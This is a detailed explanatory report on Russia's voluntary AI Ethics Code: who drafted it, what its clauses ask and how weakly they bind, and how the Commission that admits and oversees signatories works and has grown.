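# Russia's AI Ethics Code and the Commission That Oversees It

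## Who wrote the Code and what it asks of signatories

Russia's AI Ethics Code is a voluntary set of principles for people and organisations that build, supply or use civilian artificial intelligence. It is soft law, meaning published rules that guide conduct but that courts cannot enforce. An industry group, the Alliance in the Sphere of AI (the Alliance, which calls itself AI Alliance Russia in English), drafted the text with government bodies. A group of Russian companies, universities and research institutes signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021, and more than 900 organisations have now signed, according to the Code's website, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*. The Alliance also runs the secretariat of the Commission for the Implementation of the AI Ethics Code (the Commission), which has existed since May 2022 and admits new signatories.

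### The Alliance

The Alliance began in November 2019 at AI Journey, the annual AI conference of the state-controlled bank Sberbank (now Sber). *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*, from the state news agency TASS, lists the six founders that the bank's chief executive, Herman Gref, named on 8 November: Sberbank, the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group (later VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a sovereign fund. The project was to be a public-private partnership supervised by the Ministry of Economic Development. East-West Digital News reported that the six signed their agreement the next day, a few weeks after President Vladimir Putin enacted a national AI strategy running to 2030.

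AI Alliance Russia says its mission is to be the centre of AI development in the country and to secure technological leadership for Russia and for its corporate members. It was not founded to work on ethics. It collects examples of successful AI projects, awards prizes for them and advises companies that want to adopt the technology. The Code was therefore drafted inside an organisation that exists to spread AI, and several clauses on promoting the industry reflect that.

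When the Code appeared, the Alliance's only members were its six founders. By February 2024 it also had industrial members, including the property developer Samolet, the steelmaker Severstal and the petrochemical company Sibur, according to Skoltech, a Moscow technology university. By March 2025 the Alliance had 17 member companies, and its industry clubs, a looser form of participation, included over 100 organisations, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Valeria Vorobyova appointed Director of the AI Alliance* (2025). AI Alliance Russia's *Members of the AI Alliance are laying* (2026) lists T-Technologies, the group behind T-Bank, as a member. An organisation can sign the Code without belonging to the Alliance, and most signatories do not belong to it, so these figures do not show how many organisations have signed.

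The Alliance operates as an association, the "Artificial Intelligence Alliance", with a director and a supervisory board chaired by Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman. The 2021 Code names the association as the body that runs the Commission's secretariat, so the group that drafted the rules has administered them from the start.

### The President's request and the drafting

Putin raised the idea of a code before anyone had begun to write one. At AI Journey on 9 November 2019, the day the founders signed their agreement, he suggested that companies and the professional community "should contemplate drawing up a set of moral rules" for dealings between people and AI, according to TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. He returned to the idea at AI Journey on 4 December 2020, when he discussed the importance of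 creating a moral-ethical code, according to a summary of the speech in *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) by CNA, an American research organisation.

Several accounts go further and say the work began on his instruction. The best evidence is a statement by Sofia Zakharova, an official of the presidential directorate for information technology, four days after the speech. She told a conference at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university, that work on the code was starting "по поручению Президента" ("on the President's instruction"). The English column of the conference record, MGIMO University's *AI Global Dimension* (2021), has the weaker "on behalf of the President". According to HSE University, one of the signatories, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko used similar language at the signing, recalling that Putin had entrusted the AI community with an internal code of ethics.

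None of these accounts cites a written order, but they do establish that the President publicly asked for a code and that officials treated the request as an assignment. Kommersant (2021), a Russian business daily, noted that the national AI strategy and the federal AI project had also both provided for drafting a code. The Code was therefore not an industry initiative that the government later welcomed.

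Accounts differ on who wrote the Code in 2021. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* lists the Alliance, the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development as joint authors. The Alliance's own announcement lists the Alliance as developer, with "support" from those two bodies and the Presidential Administration. Chernyshenko said about 500 experts were involved. Andrey Neznamov, who also ran Sber's centre for AI regulation, headed the Alliance's working group on regulation.

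The draft went through public discussion in the autumn. At a round table in the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, Senator Irina Rukavishnikova welcomed the text but did not think it sufficient, saying its principles should find "logical development in legal norms" (AI Alliance Russia, *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council*, 2021). At the Civic Chamber, a consultative body of public figures, Alexander Kraynov of Yandex said "we need restraining mechanisms" because an AI system's errors reach millions of people (AI Alliance Russia, *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Civic Chamber*).

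A later paper, MGIMO University's *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics Development Tracks by Key Groups of Actors*, calls the Code a consensus document of all the main actors. MGIMO was a signatory, and the consensus the paper describes was between the state, business and academia. Chernyshenko said public organisations were consulted, but no account names a consumer or human-rights group among the drafters.

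The signing took place at the first international forum "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". According to AI Alliance Russia, Chernyshenko and Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Administration, attended. The signatories included all six Alliance members, the telecoms company Rostelecom, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the security firm InfoWatch, the property site Cian and several universities and research institutes. Before that day, by Kommersant's count, only three Russian companies (Sberbank, Yandex and the software firm ABBYY) had their own ethical rules for AI.

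### Scope

The preamble limits the Code to AI systems for "exclusively" civil purposes, which excludes military systems, and to ethical questions that Russian legislation and technical regulation do not already settle. The Code's scope therefore shrinks whenever parliament legislates in this area, as it did in July 2026 with Law 243-FZ, the first federal law on AI.

Within those limits, the Code addresses a wide range of "AI actors", meaning everyone with a part in the life cycle of an AI system. The term covers developers, data providers, manufacturers, operators, customers, outside experts who test models, and people who write regulations and standards. It includes foreign persons if the system operates in Russia or affects people there. This wide scope imposes little burden, since the Code is only advisory for an actor until that actor chooses to join.

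### "Must", "should" and "are encouraged to"

Section 1 of the Code has six groups of principles. The English text of the 2021 version, AI Alliance Russia's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, uses three strengths of wording. The table sorts the main demands by verb, with clause numbers in brackets.

| Group | Actors "must" | Actors "should" | Actors "are encouraged to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human interests and rights | know and obey Russian law (1.3) | give individual rights the greatest value (1.1); preserve human autonomy (1.2); check for intentional discrimination (1.4); monitor risks over the long term (1.5) | build tools that detect and prevent discrimination (1.4); assess risks (1.5) |
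| 2. Responsibility in creating and using AI | obey data law and protect personal data (2.6); inform users about security rules (2.7) | match their attention to the risk (2.1); head off morally unacceptable consequences (2.3); not let anyone use AI to cause harm (2.4); secure systems against interference (2.7) | tell users that they are dealing with AI (2.5); cooperate on the threats from "strong" AI (2.9) |
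| 3. Human responsibility | keep a person answerable for consequences (3.2) | supervise AI systems (3.1); not hand moral choice to AI (3.2) | settle who answers for what (3.2) |
| 4. Beneficial use | use systems for their stated purpose (4.1) | promote safe and ethical AI (4.2) | – |
| 5. Development of AI above competition | – | compare systems on reliable data (5.1); improve shared resources (5.3) | keep up professional competence (5.2); share news of critical vulnerabilities (5.3) |
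| 6. Transparency | – | – | give users credible information on harms and limits (6.1); raise public awareness (6.2) |

Nearly every "must" and "should" in the English text translates the same verb, *dolzhny*, in the Russian original, AI Alliance Russia's *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*. The translators chose between the two English words, so the Russian gives no basis for reading "must" as a stronger duty than "should". They also strengthened three passages, on long-term monitoring (1.5), reliable comparisons (5.1) and better shared resources (5.3), which use "should" in English but are only recommendations in Russian.

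The important distinction is therefore between clauses that use *dolzhny* and those that use *rekomenduetsya*, "it is recommended". The *dolzhny* clauses cover obedience to laws that bind everyone anyway and broad aims, such as preserving autonomy or acting responsibly. Most of what an outsider could check is only recommended, including assessing risks, telling users about the AI system, publishing the system's limits and warning other developers of a vulnerability. The sixth group is the clearest example, because its heading is about the importance of "maximum transparency" but both of its clauses are recommendations. The wording on certification against the Code (2.8) is weaker still, since actors "can" set it up if they like.

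The Code creates no legal duty, even where its wording is strong. An organisation that joins agrees to follow the Code's "recommendations", and the preamble uses the same word for the whole text. In Kommersant, Andzhey Arshavsky of Gazprom Neft, an Alliance member, called the signing a kind of declaration and "in a good sense an advertising campaign". He thought compulsion would destroy whatever was good in it.

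### Clauses worth reading closely

Clause 1.1 sets a "human-centered and humanistic approach" as the principle for judging all ethical behaviour. Individual rights and freedoms should have "the greatest value", but actors should also take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, moral and spiritual values, and the "traditions and the foundations of nations, peoples and ethnic and social groups". These can conflict with individual freedom, and the Code has no rule for resolving such conflicts. The test for a technology is also lenient, since it should "promote or not hinder" human capabilities, which allows a product that does nothing for anyone's development.

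On discrimination (1.4), the Code requires signatories to verify that algorithms and datasets do not "intentionally discriminate". This does not cover unintentional discrimination, which Kraynov described at the signing forum. He said discriminatory decisions often have nothing to do with a developer's prejudice, because a model can pick up a name or a phone number in its training data, infer nationality from it and adapt. The Code recommends, but does not require, building tools against discrimination by race, sex, political views, religion and other traits, whether or not it is intentional.

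The clause ends with an exemption in brackets. If an actor declares rules under which a system treats groups of users differently, and segments users by those same traits, the result does not count as discrimination. This has innocent uses, such as a children's version of a service or a discount for pensioners. Read literally, though, it also covers a lender that announces worse terms for one nationality. Other Russian law may forbid that, in which case clause 1.3 would require the lender to obey that law.

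Clause 1.5 encourages actors to assess risks themselves. It welcomes assessment by a neutral third party or an authorised official body only for "critical applications", and then only "in special cases". The Russian verb, *privetstvuetsya* ("is welcome"), is milder than a recommendation. An outside assessment must not harm the system's performance or information security, and it must protect the developer's intellectual property and trade secrets. These conditions, and the lack of a definition of a critical application, give developers several ways to decline one. Ruslan Ibragimov, an HSE lawyer and MTS vice-president who helped draft the Code, therefore overstated the clause when he said that the Code "prescribes the need for an independent assessment" of risks.

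Clause 2.5 encourages actors to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system that affects their rights and critical areas of their lives, and to let them end the interaction. This would presumably cover a medical or credit system, but probably not an ordinary shopping chatbot. China's code, which a committee at its science ministry published in September 2021, a month before Russia's, has a broader exit right. According to MGIMO University's summary, it lets a person refuse to interact with AI at any time.

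Clause 2.9 is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (AI systems). Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves its own design and the improved version then does the same. The text under the heading doesn't mention this process and instead covers universal or "strong" AI, meaning systems with general rather than narrow abilities. The Code encourages actors to cooperate in working out how such systems might arise and in preventing threats from them. It also includes a sentence with no counterpart elsewhere in the document: "The use of 'strong' AI technologies should be under the control of the state."

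The Code does not specify which state body would exercise this control, by what means, or at what point a system counts as strong. Speakers at the signing forum disagreed about when the question would arise. Kommersant reports estimates from seven to ten years up to several decades, and the acting head of the defence ministry's research directorate called for "guaranteed control" over such work. The Code's sentence on state control requires nothing of signatories, but it shows that the drafters reserved the most powerful technology for the government in a document of industry principles.

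Clause 3.2 bars actors from passing moral choice, or responsibility for consequences, to a machine. It requires that "a person" always answer for what an AI system does. Although the group heading refers to humans, the definition in brackets includes any legal entity that Russian law recognises as responsible, so the "person" can be a company. The clause encourages the developer, operator and customer to work out who is responsible for a mistake according to their roles, but does not settle the question itself.

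### The international version

The Alliance later issued a second English text for signatories abroad, a booklet also titled *AI Ethics Code*. AI Alliance Russia reports that 33 organisations from 22 countries joined on one occasion. The booklet keeps every clause in all six groups. It is more faithful than the first translation in places, and it again words as encouragement the three passages that the first had made stricter.

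What changes is the Code's attachment to Russia:

| Subject | 2021 text | International version |
|---|---|---|
| Law that actors must obey (1.3, 2.6) | legislation of the Russian Federation | "national legislation" |
| Legal basis | the Russian Constitution, the national AI strategy, the National Security Strategy and other Russian documents | the actors' national legislation and international treaties |
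| "National priorities" (2.1, 4.2) | actors should take them into account | no mention |
| Who counts as an AI actor | persons whose AI systems operate in Russia or affect people there | no territorial limit |
| Cooperation (5.3) | a "national school" of AI development, Russian investors | an "international school", investors of any country |
| Body that runs the Commission and its secretariat | the Alliance | a blank space |

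Some of these edits have consequences that the editors may not have intended. Replacing Russian law with "national legislation" means that the legal clauses differ in content between signatories, so conduct that complies in one country may breach the Code in another. The sentence on state control remains, with "general" AI in place of "strong", but it is no longer obvious which state it refers to.

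None of this changes the Code's substance, although there have been calls to do so. Tatyana Matveeva, who headed the presidential directorate for information technology, said at the signing that the Code should stay open to revision as technology developed. Putin called for an update in a speech in late 2023, according to an opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2023).

The blank space is in the clause on the Commission, which says that its functioning and secretariat are "administered by the", followed by a gap and then "with the participation of other interested organizations". The most likely explanation is that the booklet is a template and a partner body in another country could put its own name there, but the Alliance does not explain the gap in the text. A foreign organisation that reads only this version learns that it should apply to a Commission, but not who runs it.

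## How an organisation joins and how the Commission works

An organisation joins the Code by submitting a signed application and getting the Commission's approval. The procedure is the same for a state corporation as for a sole trader. Sosna, an invented example, is a company with 40 staff in Tomsk that sells software for ranking job applicants. Such software can easily discriminate, so a code of ethics might change how a firm like Sosna behaves.

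### The application

Under the May 2022 edition of the Commission's rules, published by AI Alliance Russia, Sosna can apply by post, email or online form, or through state systems such as GosKlyuch, a government app for electronic signatures. The rules do not require Sosna to describe its software, have it tested or show that it already follows the Code, and they mention no fee.

Sosna becomes a signatory only when the Commission approves it, although the rules call accession *zayavitelny*, which means that an applicant only has to declare its wish to join. The Commission can also refer an applicant for further discussion at one of its own meetings, the assembly of ethics officers or the Supervisory Board. (This board is meant to coordinate state authorities, business, experts and religious denominations, and appears to be separate from the Alliance's own supervisory board.) These rules imply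 that the Commission can refuse an applicant, but they contain no grounds for refusal, no duty to give reasons and no appeal. A headline from AI Alliance Russia on the Commission's website announces 39 approvals together, so the Commission seems to approve applicants in batches.

The secretariat then has one working day to publish Sosna's name and its ethics officer's details in the register. A signatory list that AI Alliance Russia posted in October 2025 includes only the organisations' names.

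### What a signatory must do, and what it may gain

Sosna's one concrete task is to appoint an ethics officer, the employee who implements the Code internally and answers the Commission's letters. The Russian text of the Code, from AI Alliance Russia, recommends making the appointment on joining or within two months. Sosna may also set up an internal ethics committee.

Under the Commission's rules, the officer promotes the Code inside the company, attends the assembly of ethics officers and supplies information on request, unless it is confidential. If the officer misses more than two assemblies, or repeatedly ignores requests without good reason, the secretariat may ask Sosna to appoint someone else, but the rules set no other consequence for ignoring requests.

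Draft model rules for ethics officers, also from AI Alliance Russia, are more demanding. They have the officer monitor compliance from design to operation, run a channel for reports of breaches and report to management at least once a year. But signatories can adapt the rules to their own needs, and the rules leave the officer in a weak position. If Sosna's officer suspects that the software marks down women, she can ask other departments for information, but not for trade secrets, which may well include the ranking model. She can report a likely breach to the Commission, but management can remove her from the role, and the rules describe protection from discipline for such a report as only "desirable". An explanatory note requires her to act if the company knowingly breaks the Code, but refers her to a clause 4.1.7 that does not exist. The nearest match, clause 4.7, requires an officer who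 cannot do the job, for example because of a conflict of interest, to tell the company and the Commission and step down.

AI Alliance Russia's model for internal committees has a similar weakness. The committee meets at least quarterly, can order a review of a product's risks, and makes decisions that bind all staff. But its members are all employees, and its chairman can drop a question at any stage or cancel the result of a vote.

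In return, clause 2.1 in the second part of the Code provides that joining and following it "may be taken into account" in decisions about support measures and in other dealings with the signatory. The clause doesn't specify any grant, tax break or tender, and "may" leaves the choice to whoever awards the support. Sosna could mention its signature in a grant application but could not insist that the signature count. The more certain benefits are a vote in the Commission's elections, the right to stand, a chance to work on its recommendations and some publicity. The Commission can also recommend leading organisations for recognition.

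### Leaving the register

Sosna can leave at any time by applying to do so. The secretariat can also remove it if the company is liquidated or reorganised, if it breaks the Code, or if the Commission confirms that it does not meet the Code's requirements. The procedure for expulsion is unclear, because under one clause the Commission only proposes expulsions to the Supervisory Board, and the clause on removal does not specify who makes the final decision. The rules do not provide for a warning, a hearing or a public notice.

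The Code's wording makes expulsion even harder. The Code only recommends risk assessments, so Sosna could skip one and argue that it had not broken any rule.

### Who sits on the Commission

A general meeting of ethics officers and signatories elected the first Commission on 30 May 2022, according to AI Alliance's *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia*. The chairman was Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank. Of the other nine members, five came from universities, two from companies (Yandex and MTS), one from the Skolkovo Foundation, which supports technology start-ups, and one from a think tank, the Center for Strategic Research. Sberbank, Yandex and MTS were all founders of the Alliance.

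The rules call for the Commission to have at least seven members, with a balance between business on one side and scientific and public organisations on the other. Members serve two-year terms and can be re-elected any number of times. The Commission decides by simple majority, and the chairman then confirms the decision. The Alliance, as secretariat, organises the voting.

The ethics officers voted again in July 2024 and re-elected Neznamov. AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024) lists four of the nine original members among those elected, along with newcomers from medical technology, law and online video. Neither announcement gives the number of candidates or the votes cast, so it is unclear whether either election was contested. The two-year terms ran out in July 2026, and the Alliance does not appear to have announced another vote.

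In April 2026 the Commission's website showed 23 people. Several hold more than one post, and the table sorts them by the main one.

| Type of employer | People | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | Sberbank, Yandex, MTS, VimpelCom, INSEK, LANIT-TERKOM, Globus IT, Newdiamed, FtisisBioMed |
| Universities | 6 | MGIMO, HSE, ITMO, St Petersburg State University, Financial University, Neymark University |
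| Associations and non-profits | 5 | the Alliance, the software association RUSSOFT, Internet Video Association, Guild of Russian Lawyers, Center for Global IT Cooperation |
| State and development bodies | 3 | Skolkovo Foundation, a Moscow health department centre, the government's Analytical Center (observer) |

The Alliance runs the Commission's secretariat and also has a seat on the Commission, held by its first deputy director general, Stanislav Kulbyatsky. No member comes from a consumer, patient or human-rights organisation, so no member's work is to represent people who have been refused a loan or a job by an algorithm.

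The Commission has seven working groups. The original three cover risk assessment methods, examples of good practice, and how effectively the Code is implemented. The other four cover medicine, education, justice, and journalism and mass communications. The journalism group is the newest; Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) still counted six groups. The groups draft most of the Commission's guidance. Neznamov belongs to at least four of them.

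### Assessment and complaints

Under the 2022 rules, the group on effectiveness is responsible for drawing up criteria for judging a signatory's compliance and for assessing how well the Code is being implemented. According to the website, the group also assesses whether individual signatories comply. In April 2026 it had six members, and the register listed almost 1,300 organisations.

The website lists each of the six under an organisation that has signed the Code. One of them is Neznamov, so an assessment of Sberbank would come from a group that includes a Sberbank executive. The model rules for internal committees bar members from voting when they have a conflict of interest, but the Commission's own rules do not. The Commission's rules also give no one the right to inspect a signatory's systems or files. The Commission can only ask for information, and Sosna could withhold anything confidential.

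Neznamov said in 2022 that Russia had developed "the tools to monitor compliance" as well as the Code. No assessment or expulsion of a signatory appears to have been made public. The Commission must also prepare an annual report on implementation for the Supervisory Board, but the rules do not require it to publish the report, and it seems never to have done so. When Neznamov summed up the first two years in July 2024, he listed signing rounds, new signatories, declarations, recommendations and a forthcoming book. He is not reported to have said how many signatories had been checked. Some may have been checked privately, but Sosna's customers have no way to find out.

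Members of the public can use a form on the Commission's website to ask a question or report an unethical use of AI. The Commission promises a review and a reply, and it publishes answers to the most important and frequent questions. The two answers on the site in April 2026 discuss whether people should always know that they are dealing with AI and whether to trust information from generative AI. Neither concerns a complaint against a company, and the Commission does not appear to have published the outcome of any such complaint. The 2022 rules contain no procedure for public complaints, so a rejected job applicant who wrote in about Sosna would have no deadline to rely on and no right to a decision.

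The rules bar the Commission from considering how executive, legislative and judicial authorities, inspectorates or the Bank of Russia apply the Code, although Global Digital Forum counts federal and regional government bodies among the signatories. The government monitors state bodies separately, at least on paper. Pankova (2023), in *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"*, reports a speech by Sergey Nakvasin, director of the government's National Center for AI Development, who said that more than 40 federal executive bodies had confirmed their commitment to AI ethics and that the government tracked both them and businesses through indexes and ratings.

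### The growth of the register

The register grew slowly at first. In October 2021, RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021) included a forecast of at least one hundred signatories by the end of that year, but the actual number was about 30. The big jump came on 18 September 2024, when 423 organisations joined at the International Technology Congress, according to AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024). DataGuidance's *Russia* gives the new total announced by the National Center for AI Development, which was 820. AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) gives a figure of more than 900, which still appears in a headline on the Commission's website, although the counter on the same site had reached 1,294 by April 2026.

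| Date | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | about 30 | AI Alliance Russia |
| May 2022 | more than four dozen | AI Alliance |
| October 2023 | over 250 | Pankova |
| July 2024 | over 380 | AI Alliance |
| September 2024 | 820 | DataGuidance |
| June 2025 | over 900 | AI Alliance |
| April 2026 | 1,294 | AI Alliance Russia |

No later count appears to be public.

More than half of the signatories in September 2024 had joined on a single day. The Commission has to approve every applicant and normally meets about once a quarter, so it seems unlikely that it looked closely at all 423 applicants for that one ceremony.

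Mass signings show that the Alliance and its partners in government can bring organisations together. Tatyana Matveeva of the Presidential Administration and Senator Irina Rukavishnikova attended the mass signing in September 2024. Smaller signings take place at business forums. According to AI Alliance's *AEF 2024* (2024), nine organisations signed at the Amur Economic Forum in May 2024, with the regional minister for digital development present. The October 2025 list includes several Amur organisations that probably joined at that forum, among them a state university and a soybean research institute.

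The signings are poor evidence of how AI companies behave, partly because many signatories are not AI companies. The list includes Gazprom, Rosatom, Russian Railways, VTB Bank, dozens of universities and hospitals, and many small software firms and sole traders. The Russian State Library, a planetarium and the Volgograd regional puppet theatre have also signed. Some of these bodies may use AI, and they can join because the Code covers customers as well as developers. Each signatory counts equally towards the total, whether it is a puppet theatre or a maker of facial-recognition software.

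The number of signatories is difficult to verify. The Alliance was claiming more than 900 by October 2025, but the numbering on the list from that month stops at 453, and a few names, such as Rosatom's Technical Academy, appear twice. The list seems to leave out foreign organisations, but there were only about 80 of them a few months earlier, too few to account for the gap. The list may be out of date.

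### The search for foreign signatories

The Alliance began to recruit abroad after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It presented the Code to an AI advisory council in Uzbekistan that October. The first large group, 15 companies, joined at the Russia-Africa forum in 2023. Pankova reports that by October of that year Sofia Zakharova of the Presidential Administration counted 19 foreign signatories from 16 countries, so most of the signatories had joined at the forum. Four Belarusian organisations joined at an AI forum in Belarus, and six more joined at a later event at the country's National Academy of Sciences.

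Iran instead signed a memorandum in Tehran in the winter of 2023–24 to cooperate on the ethics of AI. The memorandum is an agreement to explore the subject together and should not be counted as joining the Code.

The largest group of foreign organisations to join at once, 33 from 22 countries, signed in June 2025 at the Global Digital Forum in Nizhny Novgorod. Ten of the countries are African, and the others include Cuba, Myanmar, Serbia and Saudi Arabia. Only two, Portugal and the United Kingdom, take part in Western sanctions against Russia. The Alliance put the number of foreign companies at over 80 after this round, up from the "more than 50" that Global Digital Forum had reported before the signing. Foreign organisations then made up about a tenth of the register.

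The Alliance's announcement names the 22 countries but none of the 33 organisations. For an earlier round, AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at RIF 2024* (2024) identifies the British signatory as V-office, a company that signed at the Russian Internet Forum in Moscow in May 2024. Eight more foreign companies joined that October, according to AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum* (2024).

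The International Expert Council on AI Ethics, which includes signatories and specialists, gives a better idea of who these partners are. It has a stated 40 members from 23 countries, 12 of them African. Its joint heads are Fadwa AlBawardi, a Saudi consultant, and Sergey Kladko of Neymark University, who is also on the Commission. Most members run technology or consulting firms, work at universities or lead non-profits such as Kenya's Nuru Trust Network. Some have evident links to Russia. One heads the Ghana-Russia Center for Commerce and Relations, and another helps run Morocco's office for the World Youth Festival. Sberbank is the only large AI developer represented.

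The Council's main project is a document on how different cultures interpret universal ethical principles. The Council has no stated role in admitting or checking signatories. Its members' jobs suggest that the Code has given the Alliance a network of contacts, mostly in Africa and Asia, but not that foreign governments or leading foreign laboratories have adopted the Code as a standard.

### Beside UNESCO and BRICS

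Russian officials present the Code abroad as a companion to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021, a month after the Code was signed in Moscow. At a conference at MGIMO in October 2023, Tatiana Dovgalenko of Russia's UNESCO commission said Russia had begun to implement the Recommendation through the Code before UNESCO formally adopted it. Zakharova called the Code an important contribution to the Recommendation.

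Dovgalenko's version is plausible, because UNESCO spent two years preparing the Recommendation and Russia took part. Zakharova's is harder to support, since the Recommendation was weeks from adoption by late October 2021. The Code itself does not mention UNESCO. Both documents are voluntary, but states adopted the Recommendation and organisations sign the Code, so joining one does not mean joining the other. UNESCO has its own arrangement for businesses. Its *AI Ethics* reports that, at a forum in Slovenia, eight technology companies signed an agreement to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO also has one tool for rating a country's readiness and another for assessing the ethical impact of a particular system.

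The Code has made less progress within BRICS, the group of large emerging economies to which Russia belongs. Organisations from India, Indonesia and Ethiopia were among those that joined in June 2025. The Expert Council has members from Egypt, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, but none from Brazil, India, China or South Africa, Russia's oldest partners in the group. China, which has its own code, was also not among the 22 countries.

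## The guidance the Commission has issued

The Code's clauses are broad, and the Commission's working groups write the documents that apply them to particular products. Commission members and ethics officers can set up a group. Business, science and public authorities can send people to it, according to AI Alliance Russia. Some groups seem to exist for a single document. For example, Andrey Rego of MTS and Alexey Byrdin of the Internet Video Association led a group on recommendation services that is not among the seven on the Commission's website.

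A group discusses its question with outside experts and drafts a text, which the Commission publishes. Few details of this process are public, but one vote is on record. In 2024, while preparing guidance on digital imitations of people, the Commission's members discussed whether imitations of the dead could harm their users. Neznamov (2024), in *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence*, reports that they decided to bring in psychologists by "a majority of votes (43%)", presumably meaning the largest share, since 43% is less than half.

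The Commission's recommendations are voluntary, and organisations do not sign them. To join a sector code or declaration, however, an organisation has to sign it separately, even if it has already joined the main Code, and few have done so.

| Document | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on self-driving cars | 2023 | none needed |
| Recommendations on recommendation algorithms | September 2023 | none needed |
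| Declaration on responsible generative AI | March 2024 | 10 |
| Recommendations on transparency of algorithms | March 2024 | none needed |
| Recommendations on digital imitations | April 2024 | none needed |
| Declaration on responsible export of AI | by July 2024 | 10 |
| White Paper | December 2024 | none needed |
| Guidelines for general-purpose robotics | December 2024 | 6 at launch |
| Code for medicine and healthcare | April 2025 | 30 |
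| Code for education | November 2025 | draft |
| Joint medical code with the Health Ministry | June 2026 | draft |

### Self-driving cars

The Commission's first recommendations dealt with the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. For self-driving cars, the problem is whom the car should hit if it cannot avoid everyone.

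The White Paper states that all lives are equally valuable, so programmers do not face the dilemma in practice. They should make the car obey traffic rules and cause the least harm, put human safety above any other loss, and set limits on speed and visibility that suit the conditions. The car may break a traffic rule when it has no other way to avoid a collision. But developers should not program it to assess harms ethically or to choose between ways of minimising the consequences.

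This advice is hard to reconcile with the principle of least harm. If a crash is unavoidable, a car can only cause the least harm by comparing the possible outcomes, and the last recommendation seems to forbid that. The developers whom Neznamov quotes mostly reply that the situation will hardly ever arise. Alexey Leshchankin of Yandex points out that a self-driving car sees several hundred metres around itself and that developers can rehearse thousands of dangerous situations in a simulator. This is a good reason to expect the dilemma to be rare, but programmers still need to know what the car should do when it happens. A French ethics commission proposed that the car should choose at random in that case. The White Paper cites the proposal but does not adopt it.

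### Recommendation algorithms and transparency

The September 2023 guidelines on recommendation algorithms cover the systems that choose which films, products or posts a user sees. AI Alliance's *The Commission for the Implementation of the Code of Ethics* (2023) describes the guidelines as a summary of acceptable practice in designing and running such systems, for companies to adopt voluntarily. The White Paper advises that a service can ethically offer people things outside their usual tastes, provided that the algorithm is unbiased and offers variety to everyone. Russian law already goes further on disclosure. Neznamov notes that the federal law on information provides for services to inform users about recommendation technologies and to publish the rules for their use.

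The transparency recommendations of March 2024 are the most practical of the Commission's documents. AI Alliance's *Recommendations of the Commission on the Implementation of the Code of Ethics* (2024) sets out three occasions for disclosure: when a developer first decides to tell the public about an algorithm, when new results change the likely consequences of using it, and when a potential client is considering it. The first disclosure should cover:

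- the goals of the training, in simple words
- the measure that the developer optimised, with formulas if necessary
- the training data and its known gaps
- the learning methods and their known weaknesses
- test results, including rates of false positives and false negatives, and the kinds of case on which the algorithm does better or worse than average.

Sosna, the invented recruitment-software firm, could work through this list in a few days. The last item would be the most useful to applicants, because it could show whether the software ranks women less accurately than men. But the first disclosure is voluntary, so Sosna can choose to publish nothing. If it does publish, it can describe its methods in a way that protects its commercial rights. The Commission does call it unethical to deliberately hinder consumers from finding defects in the training data or the algorithms, but staying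 silent would probably not count as hindering them.

The White Paper is more pessimistic about explaining how an AI system reaches a particular result. It says people can understand and explain only primitive systems, "and they do not work well". It still recommends that developers disclose goals, metrics and methods, but much of its advice is for users. It advises them to read the licence agreement, ask the developer questions, consult experts and perhaps take a course, which a rejected applicant is unlikely to do in full.

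### Digital imitations of people

The Commission defines a digital imitation as an AI model of someone's appearance, voice or behaviour, including how they communicate or make decisions. Its recommendations distinguish the term from related ones such as "deepfake" and "digital double", according to AI Alliance Russia.

Under the White Paper's version of the advice, a living person must agree explicitly to being imitated, knowing the purpose and the audience. If the person has died, the relatives must agree. Relatives or friends who make an imitation for their own use do not need the dead person's consent, although Neznamov adds that this needs "serious additional consultation with a psychologist". Whoever broadcasts an imitation should label it continuously, so that nobody mistakes its behaviour for the real person's. Developers should warn users that they may become attached to the imitation.

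The psychologists quoted in the White Paper show why the Commission wanted outside advice. Olesya Vasilyeva argues that a chatbot of a dead relative prevents grieving by keeping up the illusion that the person is alive. Marina Romanovskaya thinks it could deepen the trauma of someone in severe grief but might help in therapy, under a specialist's supervision. The recommendation on private use leaves the choice to the family, so it doesn't settle whether such chatbots help or harm people who are grieving.

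### Best practices and the White Paper

One working group, headed by Alexander Krainov of Yandex, collects examples of how organisations have dealt with ethical problems in AI. The group analyses the examples and decides which to include, but its description on the Commission's website has no criteria for the choice and no mention of checking whether a practice worked. The group's members come largely from signatories, including Yandex, Sberbank, MTS and Rosatom, so they may be judging their own employers' practices.

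The group's material also went into the White Paper, which the Commission presented at AI Journey on 12 December 2024. According to AI Alliance (2024), the other sources were research, international documents, surveys and discussions at the forums on AI ethics. A Sberbank survey on trust in generative AI helped select the ten most common questions. The White Paper has 42 questions in eight chapters, from the trolley problem to whether AI should apologise when it offends someone. Most answers give a short verdict, then recommendations, a summary of research, real cases and quotations from experts.

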